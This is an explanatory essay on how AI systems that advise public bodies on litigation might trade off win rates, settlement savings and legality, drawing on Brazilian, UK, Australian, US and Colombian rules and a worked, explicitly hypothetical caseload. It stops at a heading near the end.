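# Win rates, settlement costs and legality as competing objectives for AI that advises public bodies on litigation

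## The decision to contest, settle or concede, and the systems that advise on it

When someone sues a public body or appeals against one of its decisions, the body can contest the case, settle or concede. Contesting means defending the case until a court or tribunal rules, settling means agreeing terms with the claimant, and conceding means accepting the claim and giving the claimant what they asked for. The body may be a ministry, a benefits agency, a tax authority or a local council, and the larger ones face this choice thousands of times a year.

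Lawyers and officials used to decide unaided whether to contest, settle or concede a case. Software now estimates the chance of winning for some of them, and has started to recommend which course to take. Such a program, called a recommender, needs an objective, which is the quantity its builders tune it to maximize or minimize. They could aim for a high share of cases won, for money saved, or for the lawful outcome, meaning the one that the law, correctly applied to the full facts, requires or permits. These objectives often agree, but when they conflict, a person can go without a benefit that the law gives her while the public body counts her case as a success.

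Contesting a claim takes lawyers' time and hearing fees, and the body may still have to pay the award. Meanwhile, the claimant waits, sometimes without the income in dispute. Only a contest gives the body a ruling, which may decide the point for later cases. Settling is quicker and usually costs less than the full claim, but it doesn't establish who was right. Conceding saves most of the legal cost. It is also correct if the claim was owed, meaning that the law, correctly applied, required the body to meet it. Otherwise, the body has given away public money and may have encouraged others to ask for the same.

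A public body can also concede late, by dropping an appeal after both sides have paid most of their legal costs. In Brazil, the Attorney General's Office (Advocacia-Geral da União, AGU), which represents the federal government and its agencies in court, reviews its pending appeals to the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) and drops those it no longer thinks essential. The AGU reports that by September 2025 its lawyers had withdrawn from 969 of the 4,316 social security cases they had reviewed.

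### The settlement arithmetic

The standard way to compare the courses starts from the defendant's expected cost. Let V be the award if the claimant wins, p the defendant's estimate of its chance of losing, and K its legal costs. Then:

expected cost of contesting = pV + K

Any settlement below that sum leaves the defendant better off, on its own estimate. The claimant does a matching calculation. If she puts her chance of winning at r and her legal costs at L, she expects rV − L from a hearing and gains from any settlement above it. A bargain is possible when her minimum lies below the defendant's maximum:

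rV − L < pV + K, which is the same as (r − p)V < K + L

If the claimant and the defendant agree about the odds, there is always room for a settlement, because both save their legal costs by avoiding trial. Bargaining fails when the claimant is so much more optimistic than the defendant that the difference between their estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, multiplied by the award, exceeds their combined savings.

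Take a £20,000 claim that the defendant expects to lose with a chance of 60%, with legal costs of £3,000 for the defendant and £2,000 for the claimant. The defendant should pay anything up to £15,000 to avoid a hearing. A claimant who also believes in 60% should accept anything above £10,000. The gap of £5,000 is exactly the legal cost that they save between them. If she puts her chance at 90% instead, she holds out for £16,000 and they go to court. (This is for a system in which each side pays its own lawyers. Where the loser pays for both, the stakes rise to V + K + L, and a smaller disagreement is enough to sink the deal.)

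The formula assumes that the claimant is certain to carry on to a hearing, which matters a great deal in benefit cases because many people give up. A claimant's persistence, s, is the probability that she carries on to a hearing. If a claimant who gives up costs the body nothing, the expected cost of contesting is s(pV + K). With a persistence of 30%, the £15,000 in the example becomes £4,500. The most that a cost-minimizing defendant would offer therefore falls by 70%, although the merits of the claim have not changed.

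This calculation does not consider whether the claim is owed. p reflects how a court is likely to rule, given the evidence it receives and the skill of whoever presents it. This may be close to the legal merits when a strong claim is backed by good papers and a good lawyer, but far from them when the same claim is made by someone who does not know which document to bring.

### How a public body differs from a private defendant

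A company that settles a £20,000 claim for £10,000 has made a good bargain for its owners, and few people would expect it to offer the rest. A public body also has reason to avoid unnecessary payments, because taxpayers bear the loss. But when it withholds money that the legislature meant a person to have, the treasury gains only at that person's expense, and taxpayers also bear much of the cost of the courts where the body defends its refusal.

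Public bodies also face repeated litigation, and Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS), which pays pensions and other benefits, is sued on a scale that few companies ever reach. Jornal de Brasília's *Cresce o número de brasileiros que vão à Justiça contra o INSS* (2026) puts the number of lawsuits against it at 4.5 million and reports that judges uphold 19.6% of the benefit claims that reach court. That percentage does not show how many claimants had a good case, because a settlement that a judge approves is not a judgment upholding the claim. Between January and November 2025, the federal attorneys who defend the INSS made 770,529 settlement offers and courts approved 661,098 settlements, according to the AGU's annual management report, *Relatório de Gestão Integrado 2025*. Azevedo (2026), in *INSS dobra acordos judiciais com segurados em ações*, reports that the number of INSS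 settlements nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025.

At that volume, a negotiating habit effectively sets benefits policy. A rule of thumb that cut each approved settlement by 100 reais would keep about 66 million reais from claimants in eleven months, without anyone having to change the law or announce the cut.

The body must also apply the law that it defends in court. It first decided the claim under a statute that sets out who must be paid, and in some countries it also owes claimants a duty of fairness as a litigant. These duties are hard to reconcile with bargaining over a claim that is plainly owed. Santos (2025), in a master's dissertation on maternity pay for rural women in Brazil, found that the INSS refuses many claims that women later win through the courts, often in settlements for less than the four instalments that the INSS owed. By settling, both sides avoid a hearing and do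 better than they expected to do from one. Some of the claims may also have been doubtful on the facts, and a discount for that doubt is fair. But a woman who clearly met the conditions was entitled to all four instalments. She accepted less to be paid sooner or because she feared losing, and the statute does not reduce the benefit for either reason.

Such claims are probably not rare. INSS (2026) told the press that 84% of its benefit analyses in 2025 met its own quality standard. Some of the errors in the other 16% presumably favoured the claimant, and some may have made no difference to the result. Still, with that error rate across millions of decisions, the agency will have refused many people it should have paid, and a program that could find them would be worth having.

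### What Brazil has proposed and what it has built

The AGU's *Sandbox regulatório* (2025), by the AGU lawyer Eliza Victória Lemos and the consultant Armando Guio, proposes a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary, supervised setting in which an agency may test a new technology under relaxed procedural rules. It would first be used for disputes over benefits that the INSS has refused. The system being tested would look for patterns among the refusals and highlight potentially eligible cases. It would also generate recommendations and indicators of legal risk for internal review, help negotiate and draft out-of-court settlements, and produce internal legal documents.

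The proposed trial lasts twelve months. The team would first spend two to three months setting its objectives, hypotheses and risk protocols. One or two months of staff training would follow, then six to seven months of testing and two or three of evaluation. A committee drawn from the AGU's innovation laboratory and its strategy office would oversee the trial and decide whether to expand, revise or end it. Human supervision would follow a scheme from Singapore, in which human control increases with the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. Human review may be unnecessary when both are low, but a person has to be actively involved when both are high.

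That is a sensible frame, though much depends on what counts as harm. The accounts will show the cost to the treasury of an offer that is too generous, but nothing will record the loss to someone who accepts too little without knowing what she was due. The planned evaluation will judge the trial by institutional integrity, technical performance and the confidence of those involved, which leaves open how an evaluator would tell a lawful settlement from a merely cheap one.

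It is unclear whether the twelve-month trial ever began, but the AGU did launch Pacifica, a platform for settling social security disputes out of court. One AGU account dates the launch to September 2025 and another to October. The platform began with rural maternity pay, the benefit that Santos studied. According to the AGU, mediation opens immediately after the INSS refuses a claim, and the platform compares the woman's documents with the rules and with records of similar disputes resolved out of court, using data that three institutions exchange. The AGU's management report describes the technology as a hybrid of AI and conventional programming, gives an average resolution time of six days in the last quarter of 2025, and mentions an expansion of the pilot to 20 states in partnership with the federal public defenders.

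Six days is much shorter than a lawsuit, and because mediation comes right after the refusal, the platform can reach women who would never have sued. It can therefore deliver owed claims to people with low persistence, whom a purely cost-minimizing defendant would ignore.

The published results are harder to interpret. The management report gives Pacifica an agreement rate of 88% and an "accuracy" of 94%, while according to the AGU's review of the year, the platform makes it possible to grant rights in almost 60% of requests. These figures could be consistent. If Pacifica led to an offer in about 68% of requests and women accepted 88% of the offers, 60% of requests would end with a benefit. This is a guess, because the AGU does not explain how the numbers relate. It does not define accuracy either. The 94% might be the rate of agreement with what a government lawyer would have decided or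 with what a court would have ordered, or it might be the share of documents that the software read correctly.

A high agreement rate also doesn't show what the women agreed to. The 88% rate is excellent if Pacifica pays all four instalments, but if its offers resemble the court settlements that Santos describes, the process is cheaper and faster and still underpays the women. This is worth checking because Pacifica relies on past out-of-court resolutions, and any discount in those could carry over into new offers. A public table of sums owed and sums paid would show whether the women are being underpaid.

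### Tools that draft or sort, and tools that recommend

Of the systems in the AGU's published material, Pacifica comes closest to a working recommender, because its analysis bears directly on whether the government should settle. Most of the AGU's other AI does simpler work. One function in its case management system, Super Sapiens, extracts data from the claimant's opening petition and writes a summary for the lawyer. Another, Minuta Inteligente ("smart draft"), analyses the documents, identifies the legal arguments and drafts a pleading, which a government lawyer then revises and approves. A separate robot, ÁGUIA, finds the government's cases in the Supreme Court's lists for online judgment sessions. The programme of an event where the AGU presented its digital tools lists more software for managing cases and generating drafts.

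Courts also use AI to sort cases. Grupo JML's *AGU e STJ renovam acordo para reduzir litígios* describes how the STJ used it to map the AGU's cases before the court and catalogue the legal issues that recur. The cooperation agreement between the STJ and the AGU provides for technology to handle the AGU's caseload in batches, and for the court to approve settlements that the federal government and its agencies reach. This kind of sorting can show a lawyer that 3,000 appeals raise the same question, but it doesn't answer the question or indicate whether to keep litigating it.

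Risk assessment falls between sorting and recommending. The branch of the AGU that defends the central government set up a judicial risk unit in 2025, and the unit has completed its first full study of one portfolio of cases. Colombia has its state bodies score the risk of losing individual lawsuits. A risk score becomes a recommendation when someone attaches a rule to it, such as "settle everything above 70%". That rule may be in an office manual rather than the software, so an auditor who examines only the code could miss that the score is used as a recommendation.

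Drafting tools also deserve some suspicion, because they change the cost of one option. The Minuta Inteligente pilot, for example, produces defences in lawsuits over fraud connected with the INSS. Suppose that such a tool cuts the defendant's legal costs in the £20,000 example from £3,000 to £1,000. The expected cost of contesting falls from £15,000 to £13,000, and so does the most that the defendant would pay to settle. At the margin, more claimants will face a defence, even though the software isn't designed to favour contesting and gives no advice on the case. This effect would be weaker if the tool drafted settlement offers as easily as defences.

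Lawyers who approve the drafts are supposed to guard against this sort of drift, and they seem to know they need help, since 81% of the 1,122 respondents to an AGU survey asked for training in AI. The AGU will probably add more tools. *AGU inaugura datacenter para inteligência artificial própria* (Jornal de Brasília, 1 December 2026) reported that the AGU had opened a data centre for its own AI, to reduce its dependence on global platforms.

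### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

The usual argument for these systems is that they increase efficiency. *Inteligência Artificial e Transformação Digital da Advocacia Pública Brasileira* (Conceição, 2026), for example, studies how the AGU's case management system and its newer generative tools do so. But "efficient" means nothing until someone specifies what the system should produce, and for a recommender that means specifying its objective. If the builders do not choose an objective deliberately, they choose one by default when they decide which past decisions the system should imitate or which dashboard metric should increase.

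No database records which outcome was lawful, so builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The AGU already publishes several figures that could serve, including its judicial success rate, which was 69.8% in 2025, above target. It also has a target for reducing litigation. It credits its central government lawyers with saving 14.5 billion reais in 2025 through more than 33,000 settlements, including 7.7 billion that the government avoided paying out because of them. The AGU has not said that it tunes Pacifica to any of these measures, but figures like these are the most readily available to any legal department that buys a recommender and wants to know whether it works.

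Each of these measures tracks something worthwhile, up to a point. Litigation falls when the INSS pays people correctly the first time, but also when people give up on suing. A settlement saves money whether it reduces an inflated claim or an honest one.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When their budget or promotion depends on a number, even honest people look for the easiest way to change it, and that may have little to do with the goal the number was meant to track. The length of the INSS queue, for example, depends on how it is counted. When the government announced in October 2026 that the queue had fallen to 1.2 million, the minister also defended a change in the counting criterion and denied that the change was connected to the coming election, according to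 Jornal de Brasília's *Previdência reduz fila do INSS para 1,2 milhão* (2026). The new criterion may well be better, but readers can no longer tell from the count how much less time people spend waiting.

### An invented caseload

Real caseloads do not record which claims were owed, so it helps to use a hypothetical one that does. In this example, a benefits agency faces 100 appeals, each for £10,000. Each hearing that takes place costs the agency £2,000, win or lose. The tribunal awards either £10,000 or nothing.

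| Type | Appeals | Is the claim owed? | Does the claimant have a lawyer? | Persistence | Chance that the body wins at a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 10% |
| B | 30 | Yes | No | 30% | 70% |
| C | 30 | No | Not specified | 80% | 90% |
| D | 10 | The law is unsettled | Not specified | 100% | 50% |

The numbers are made up and are not estimates for any real agency. The contrast between types A and B is deliberately stark. The law requires the agency to pay all 60 of these people, so every hearing it wins against them is an error by the tribunal. The two groups differ only in whether they have a lawyer. Everyone with a lawyer carries on to a hearing, and the agency wins one in ten of those hearings. Seven in ten of the people without a lawyer give up before the hearing, and the agency beats most of those who remain, perhaps because they bring the wrong evidence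 or do not know which point to argue.

Type C contains claims that the agency was right to refuse. Most of these claimants continue their appeals anyway, and the tribunal wrongly finds for them in one case in ten. In type D, nobody can yet say whether the agency owes the money, because the appeals depend on a legal question that no court whose rulings bind the others has answered.

An agency with decent records could estimate the last two columns of the table from its past cases, but not the third column. The records show who won and who gave up, and for type B both facts would mislead the agency.

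## What the law requires of a public body that is sued

A benefits agency that is sued can have different problems with legality. It may refuse to pay money it owes, even if it defends the case fairly. It may owe nothing but win by withholding a letter that would have helped the claimant. Or it may correctly follow its own policy but never have had the power to adopt it. A recommender that detects the first problem could miss the other two.

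### Entitlement, conduct and policy

Entitlement is about whether the body owes the claimant what they are claiming. That depends on the statute and the claimant's circumstances, and a court or tribunal can decide it case by case. Conduct is about how the body behaves once the dispute begins: what it discloses, how long it takes, and whether it makes the claimant prove things it already knows. Policy is about whether officials had the power to apply the rule or formula behind the decision. Officials lacked that power in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debts calculated from averaged income.

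Suppose a council's guidance bars anyone with more than £5,000 in savings from a housing grant, although the statute sets no such limit. The council refuses a tenant with £6,000, and she challenges the refusal, arguing only that some of the savings belong to her sister. The council's lawyer discloses every document, and the tribunal rejects her argument. The council conducted the litigation properly, but it still owed her the grant, and it owed grants to the other tenants it refused only because of their savings. A program that assesses one file at a time and treats the council's guidance as the law would recommend contesting all of these tenants' claims.

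These questions can also go to different courts, as HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, describes in its staff guidance, *Resolving tax disputes* (2017). The First-tier Tribunal decides how much tax is due, but it generally has no power to decide whether HMRC has kept to its public-law duties, such as acting fairly and consistently. A taxpayer may accept that the statute makes the tax due and still argue that HMRC's published guidance entitled him to expect better treatment. For that he usually has to seek judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, so one dispute may need both hearings. If he succeeds, the lawful outcome differs from what the tax statute alone would produce, and a recommender built only on the statute would get his case wrong.

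### HMRC's Litigation and Settlement Strategy

The same guidance explains HMRC's Litigation and Settlement Strategy, which is precise enough to work through by hand. HMRC introduced the strategy in 2007 and revised it substantially in 2011. It covers all tax disputes outside the criminal courts. In an October 2025 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance* (2025), a Treasury minister confirmed that the strategy applies to both multinationals and individuals.

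HMRC is usually the side claiming money, so when it concedes, it gives up tax. It must resolve every dispute in accordance with the law, so its stated aim of the "best practicable return for the Exchequer" is not a savings target. In its guidance, "cost-effective" means finding the right tax at the lowest cost. If HMRC believes that £125,000 is legally due, it cannot settle for £100,000.

The official handling a dispute first has to work out how many lawful answers it has. An "all or nothing" dispute has only two, because the tax is either due or not. Officials who think a dispute is all or nothing should test that view, preferably with the taxpayer, because the dispute may have several defensible answers or break down into smaller disputes.

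If a dispute really is all or nothing, HMRC may not settle for part of the amount, and its next step depends on whether it expects to win. It forms its own view in consultation with its solicitors, and it considers outside legal advice but isn't bound by it. If HMRC expects to win and litigation would be effective and efficient, it accepts nothing less than 100% of the tax, interest and penalties at stake. If the taxpayer won't pay that, the dispute goes to the tribunal. If HMRC expects to lose, it usually concedes the whole amount.

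In an all-or-nothing dispute over £100,000 where a hearing would cost HMRC £10,000, a 60% chance of winning makes litigation worth £50,000 on average. A commercial creditor would gladly accept £70,000, but under the strategy HMRC should refuse even £95,000. With a 40% chance, litigation is still worth £30,000 on average and a commercial creditor would hold out for about that much, but HMRC would normally drop the claim. The strategy gives up money in both situations because the statute could never produce a liability of £70,000 or £30,000. It also makes small errors near 50% expensive, since moving the estimate from 48% to 52% turns a full concession into a demand for full payment.

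HMRC's rule would also forbid the discounted settlements for rural maternity pay that Santos found in Brazil, because a woman is owed either all four instalments or none.

There are exceptions in both directions. HMRC may litigate a case that it expects to lose if it needs a precedent to clarify the law, if so much revenue is at stake that it will not give way without an adverse judgment, or if conceding the principle would cause uncertainty elsewhere in the tax system. It may also drop a case that it expects to win:

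- The sum may be too small to justify the work, although HMRC can still pursue a small sum to influence taxpayers' behaviour or to defend an important principle.
- Litigating one dispute may get in the way of resolving several others with the same taxpayer. HMRC regards this as rare and requires formal approval.
- A cooperative taxpayer may have changed its practices for good, in which case HMRC can occasionally leave earlier years alone.
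- The taxpayer may be unable to pay. If insolvency proceedings are unlikely to bring in more, HMRC can accept a low offer.

HMRC treats these exceptions as lawful partly because a 2005 statute gives it discretion over how it collects and manages tax. HMRC does not extend that discretion to package deals, in which each side gives up an unrelated point regardless of its merits.

Many disputes have a range of possible figures. A shop may have lost its sales records, or two respectable methods may give different values for the same shares. HMRC then asks which results a tribunal would be reasonably likely to reach, and it can settle only for one of those. HMRC gives the example of a single issue on which the tax may be £100,000, £200,000 or £250,000, depending on how one sees the facts. It could settle for any of these three figures, but not for a compromise of £150,000.

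Within the range, HMRC has some choice. If two results are about equally likely, the gap between them is modest and the case sets no precedent, it may take the one the taxpayer is more likely to accept. If the gap is large or similar cases are waiting, it may hold out for the higher figure and defend that in court. It may not go below the range to get a quick agreement, even when the deal would look like a good return on the time spent. Scoring officials or software on money recovered per hour can conflict with this rule because it rewards quick agreements.

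The strategy offers less protection when the other side is badly represented. HMRC starts from the likely outcome of litigation, which depends partly on the evidence each side brings. A benefits agency that applied the same rule to the invented caseload would concede type A, where it wins 10% of hearings, and contest type B, where it wins 70%, although it owes the money to all 60 claimants. HMRC's guidance reduces this risk somewhat, because officials should understand the facts fully, share their own arguments and test the taxpayer's before they judge the strength of the case. An official who did that for a claimant without a lawyer might well find the missing document, but a program that applied the 50% threshold without the fact-finding would not.

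Some advisers want looser rules. In *Litigation and Settlement Strategy*, the accountancy firm Menzies complains that HMRC's strategy stops officers from making commercial decisions, although the firm would rather have the strategy than not. The complaint has some force in small, evenly balanced disputes where both sides would settle for half to avoid a hearing. But officers with more freedom to bargain could also get bigger concessions from people who are afraid of a tribunal, so the safeguards Menzies wants alongside the flexibility would have to be good.

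HMRC has indicated that it will update the rules "later this year", according to Shah in *HMRC's Litigation and Settlement Strategy*. The article's place in Tax Journal's listing, *Litigation*, suggests that he meant 2026. No update seems to have appeared so far. The listing showed no article about a new version in late November 2026, and the change log of HMRC's online manual, *Litigation and Settlement Strategy* (2023), had no entry later than February 2023 when it was archived in June 2026.

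### Brazil's permission not to contest

HMRC's officials have to predict what a tribunal would do, while Brazil's AGU relies more on what the higher courts have already decided. The AGU issued two ordinances in July 2016 and amended both in 2020. Advocacia-Geral da União's *Portaria Nº 487, de 27 de julho de 2016* (2016) covers the lawyers who represent the central government, and Advocacia-Geral da União's *Portaria Nº 488, de 27 de julho de 2016* (2016) covers those who represent federal agencies such as the INSS.

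Both ordinances allow lawyers to leave a claim uncontested, concede it, forgo an appeal or withdraw one when a listed authority supports the claim. The list includes the Supreme Court's binding summaries of its case law, its final rulings in test cases that represent many similar appeals, and formal opinions that the head of the AGU has approved. The AGU's central offices can extend the permission to a new topic if a precedent's reasoning covers it and there is no other relevant ground for contesting the claim.

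Different rules govern when the two groups of lawyers may follow precedents of the STJ, the court that has the last word on most federal statutes. Ordinance 487 authorizes central government lawyers to follow them directly, within limits their head office sets in reference opinions. Under Ordinance 488, the head office of the agencies' lawyers "may" instruct them to follow such a precedent. When preparing the instruction, it must consider how likely a higher court is to reverse the precedent and whether to make settlement offers in bulk. A woman suing the INSS may therefore have a clear STJ ruling on her side and still face a defence while the head office decides whether to issue the instruction.

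Under Ordinance 487, a central government lawyer who finds a matching precedent must still contest the claim if the facts are in dispute, the claim is out of time, the government has already paid, the sums look wrong, or a later ruling or statute has superseded the precedent. If none of these or the ordinance's other exceptions applies, the lawyer files a petition within the deadline for a defence, either conceding the claim or explaining why the government will not contest it. The petition must also ask the court not to order the government to pay the other side's legal fees. The lawyer records the reasons in the AGU's case management system and does not need a superior's approval.

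This is a good basis for a recommender, because matching a claim to a published precedent is a narrower task than predicting who will win, and a lawyer can check the match by reading both. But the exception for disputed facts limits its use. A claim for rural maternity pay often depends on whether the woman worked the land, which a precedent on the law does not settle.

Another exception is harder to reconcile with paying claims that are owed. Since 2020, Ordinance 487 has also preserved the duty to contest where the government could offer a settlement under head-office guidance. The lawyer may still respond with an offer even if the claim matches binding precedent in every respect. Both ordinances also say that they do not displace settlements that end the litigation and save the treasury money. The saving might come from interest and legal fees, which would do the claimant little harm if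 she received the full benefit, but the wording does not prevent it from coming out of the benefit itself.

Department heads may also authorize central government lawyers not to appeal when an appeal would damage the AGU's strategy on the legal point. This reason for abandoning a case does not depend on whether the claim is owed, and it can apply even when the AGU thinks its argument is right.

### Australian and American rules

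Australia's Legal Services Directions 2017, which the Attorney-General issued to federal agencies and their lawyers, put more weight on conduct. They require an agency to act as a model litigant, which means meeting a higher standard of fairness than a private party. The agency has to assess its prospects early, deal with claims promptly and pay legitimate claims without litigation. It can defend a case firmly, but it should not make the other side prove what the agency knows to be true, take advantage of a claimant who lacks the money to pursue a legitimate claim, or rely on a technical defence unless its own interests would otherwise suffer.

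A separate appendix to the Directions covers claims for money. An agency may settle only if there is at least a meaningful prospect that a court would find it liable, so it cannot pay off a clearly spurious claim merely because a defence would cost more. If there is such a prospect, the agency may weigh its chances and its legal costs when deciding what to pay. An Australian agency with a 60% chance of losing a £20,000 claim could therefore offer £12,000, even if no court would award that sum. But if the agency knows that it owes the full £20,000, its duty to pay legitimate claims should stop it from offering only £12,000.

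The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is closer to Australia than to HMRC. Its appeals office may settle for an amount that reflects the "hazards of litigation", meaning each side's risk of losing in court. If the £100,000 dispute were a $100,000 one, IRS officials with a 60% chance of winning could accept $60,000, while HMRC would have to insist on the full amount. But the IRS's procedural rules prohibit settlements based on nuisance value. Officials may not demand $5,000 from a taxpayer who owes nothing just because a hearing would cost him more, and they may not give up $5,000 of tax that is owed just to save themselves trouble.

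The nuisance rule would be useful for a benefits agency because it requires someone to ask why a settlement was discounted. The settlement formula does not distinguish a discount for real doubt about the claim from one that a claimant accepts only because she cannot wait.

### Candour and the Hillsborough Law

In English judicial review, the public body must give the court a full and accurate account of how it made its decision, including the facts that help the claimant. This is called the duty of candour, and judges developed it. A standard case on the duty is *Huddleston* (1986), which a student brought against Lancashire County Council. In the Court of Appeal, Sir John Donaldson said that a public body should conduct judicial review with its cards face up, since it holds most of them at the start.

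The duty of candour concerns information, so a department that discloses every unhelpful email can still argue that its decision was lawful. The department would probably not have to give the claimant a recommender's risk score. According to HMRC's guidance, litigation privilege protects documents that a party creates mainly for use in legal proceedings, and a forecast of the department's chances in court seems to be such a document. If the same program had also helped to make the original refusal, privilege would be much harder to claim for its output at that stage, because that output would be part of the decision that the department has to explain.

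The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, better known as the Hillsborough Law, would create a statutory duty of candour. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool fans and that police officers tried to blame on the supporters. The bill would require public authorities and officials to be open with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026). Failing in that duty, or misleading the public, would be a criminal offence. The duty would probably not apply to a benefit appeal, which is neither an inquiry nor an inquest. The bill's mandatory codes of conduct for public authorities might cover everyday litigation, depending on what each authority writes into its code.

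Progress on the bill has been slow. The government introduced it in September 2025 and had to carry it over into a new session of Parliament the following spring (Parallel Parliament, *Public Office Accountability Bill Carry Over*, 2026). The House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute about how the duty should apply to the intelligence services. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to pass it within weeks, but it was still in the Lords that autumn. UK Parliament dates the current version to 21 October, and a week later PoliticsHome published an opinion piece, *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), complaining that the bill was getting too little attention.

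### Who can enforce these rules

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC's strategy | HMRC's own managers and commissioners; the High Court, through judicial review | Managers can refuse a settlement; the court can quash a decision that is unlawful in public law |
| AGU ordinances | Ordinance 487 names no outside enforcer | No stated penalty; the claimant relies on the court to apply the precedent |
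| Australian Directions | The Attorney-General | The Attorney-General can impose sanctions; the other side cannot raise the breach in court |
| IRS settlement rules | The IRS itself | The taxpayer can ask a court to decide the tax, and may recover legal costs if the government's position lacked substantial justification |
| Candour in judicial review | The court hearing the case | The court can order disclosure, draw inferences against the body and award costs |
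| Duty in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill | Prosecutors and criminal courts, if the bill becomes law | Conviction for a criminal offence |

A claimant can use very little of this directly. The model litigant duties would help a person without a lawyer more than anything else in the table, but she cannot rely on them in her own case because Australia's Judiciary Act 1903 reserves enforcement to the Attorney-General. In Britain she could in theory seek judicial review of a department's failure to follow its published strategy, but someone who has struggled with a tribunal form is unlikely to start a High Court case.

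Public bodies tend to focus internal oversight on their largest settlements. After a parliamentary committee accused HMRC of favouring big businesses, including Goldman Sachs, HMRC announced that an assurance commissioner would oversee large settlements. Professional Adviser's *HMRC to review large disputes after damning report* adds that three commissioners would consider every dispute over £100 million. The campaign group UK Uncut challenged the Goldman Sachs settlement in court and lost. HMRC's reforms guard against conceding too much to a powerful opponent. A benefits agency is more likely to concede too little to people with little power, in thousands of small cases that no commissioner will see. That is one reason to consider writing the rules into the software as hard constraints.

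### Whether to contest an arguable claim

All of these rules allow a public body to contest some claims for which it may turn out to be liable, and for good reasons. A body that paid every arguable claim would pay many that the law does not support, including most of type C in the invented caseload. It would also be deciding legal questions that the legislature left to the courts. HMRC's guidance for its share valuers, *SVM120080*, tells them not to stop defending a legal principle for fear of losing, as long as the arguments are good. If the legislation is unclear, a ruling either way settles its meaning, and a defeat at least shows Parliament what to amend.

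Under the same guidance, the chance of success is the overriding factor in choosing which cases to litigate, and cases with worse than even odds need special justification. This is a sensible way to ration lawyers' time, but it also means that HMRC will tend to take its strongest cases to court, so a high win rate is not evidence that its decisions are generally right.

The opposing view is that a public body has no legitimate interest in winning as such. Craggs (2011), in *HMRC 'refresh' their litigation and settlement strategy*, even suggested that litigating a case HMRC expects to lose is arguably an abuse of power. In benefits law, the House of Lords came close to making the search for the right answer a shared duty in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), where Baroness Hale described deciding a claim as a cooperative investigation. The claimant supplies the information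 she has, and the department, which knows the rules, has to ask the right questions.

Craggs's suggestion goes too far for cases about unsettled law. If 5,000 people have the same claim and nobody knows what the statute means, a test case that the department will probably lose may be the quickest way to get them all a binding answer. But the department should choose a claimant with competent lawyers and pay her costs whatever the result, because she is doing the public a service at her own risk.

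When the law is clear, whether an agency should contest a claim depends largely on why the claim is only arguable, and the agency cannot learn that from its probability of losing alone. Two witnesses may honestly disagree about whether a man could walk 50 metres last March. The agency cannot resolve that from its files, and a hearing in which it discloses everything it knows is a fair way to find out. But a claim may look arguable because the claimant has not sent a medical report that the agency could get from her doctor. The agency then has a good chance of winning and no good reason to contest the claim until it has asked for the report.

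## How a system estimates the chance of losing

The settlement formula includes p, the defendant's estimate of its chance of losing. Some public bodies get p from a form that a lawyer fills in, and software can learn to estimate it from past rulings. Colombia uses a form, with a method simple enough to work through by hand.

### Colombia's scoring method

The agency that coordinates the Colombian state's legal defence issued the current rules in July 2023. Agencia Nacional de Defensa Jurídica del Estado's *Resolución 431 de 2023* (2023) covers lawsuits, arbitrations and requests to settle out of court. The lawyer handling a settlement request rates it on four criteria:

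| Criterion | High risk | Medium-high | Medium-low | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and factual basis | The law and complete facts support the claim | The law supports it, but the facts are uncertain or incomplete | The facts are complete, but no law supports it | Neither supports it |
| Evidence the claimant supplied | Relevant and useful | Relevant and useful, but not enough for an early judgment | Insufficient | Useless |
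| Existing settlement policy | A policy favours settling on this legal issue | The body's settlement committee has agreed to settle similar facts and claims | The committee has agreed to settle analogous facts | None of these |
| Precedent | Ample or repeated rulings against the state | At least three similar rulings against the state | Fewer than three | None, or precedent favours the state |

A spreadsheet called the matrix turns the ratings into a probability that the body would lose the lawsuit if the request failed. The risk is high above 50%, medium above 25% and up to 50%, low above 10% and up to 25%, and remote at 10% or less.

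The resolution does not include the matrix, but most of it appears in other documents. MinTIC's *Circular 33 de 2023* (2023), which instructs the technology ministry's lawyers, states that eKOGUI, the government's litigation database, weights each of the four criteria for lawsuits at 25% by default. MinTIC's *Circular 07 de 2023* (2023) lists the same default for the previous method.

The value of each level can be worked out from published scores. CRA's *Informe procesos judiciales diciembre 2023* (2024) lists the ratings of lawsuits involving Colombia's water regulator. Three medium-high ratings and a low one gave 50.75%, three medium-highs and a medium-low gave 57.5%, and three medium-lows and a low gave 28.25%. With equal weights, and writing H for medium-high, M for medium-low and L for low:

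3H + L = 203

3H + M = 230

3M + L = 113

The only solution is H = 65, M = 35 and L = 8. Most of the other scores in the list fit these values. Two do not, perhaps because of typing errors or because a lawyer changed the weights.

Suppose a former soldier asks a ministry to settle his claim for an unpaid allowance. The law supports him but some facts are uncertain (medium-high), his evidence is insufficient (medium-low), and the state has lost three similar cases (medium-high). The ministry has never settled such a claim (low). If the matrix for settlement requests uses the same weights and values as the one for lawsuits, his score is:

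(65 + 35 + 8 + 65) / 4 = 43.25%

That is a medium risk. If the ministry's committee had agreed to settle similar claims before, the policy rating would rise to medium-high and the score to 57.5%, which is a high risk, even though nothing about the soldier's claim would have changed.

Counting past settlements can be reasonable. A committee that keeps settling one kind of claim may have learned from defeats in court, and it will probably settle the next one too, which matters for budgeting. But if a ministry has always refused to settle, counting settlements lowers its estimated chance of losing the next claim, which then looks like a reason to refuse again.

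The evidence criterion has a similar problem because it covers only what the claimant supplied. If the soldier's service record is in the ministry's own archive but he did not attach a copy, his claim scores lower than it would with one, even though the ministry could find the record in an afternoon.

Averaging also treats the criteria as interchangeable. A claim with useless evidence but medium-high ratings on everything else scores 50.75%. The method therefore predicts that the state will probably lose, although a lawyer would normally expect it to win against someone who cannot prove her case.

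### An accounting tool that reaches the settlement committee

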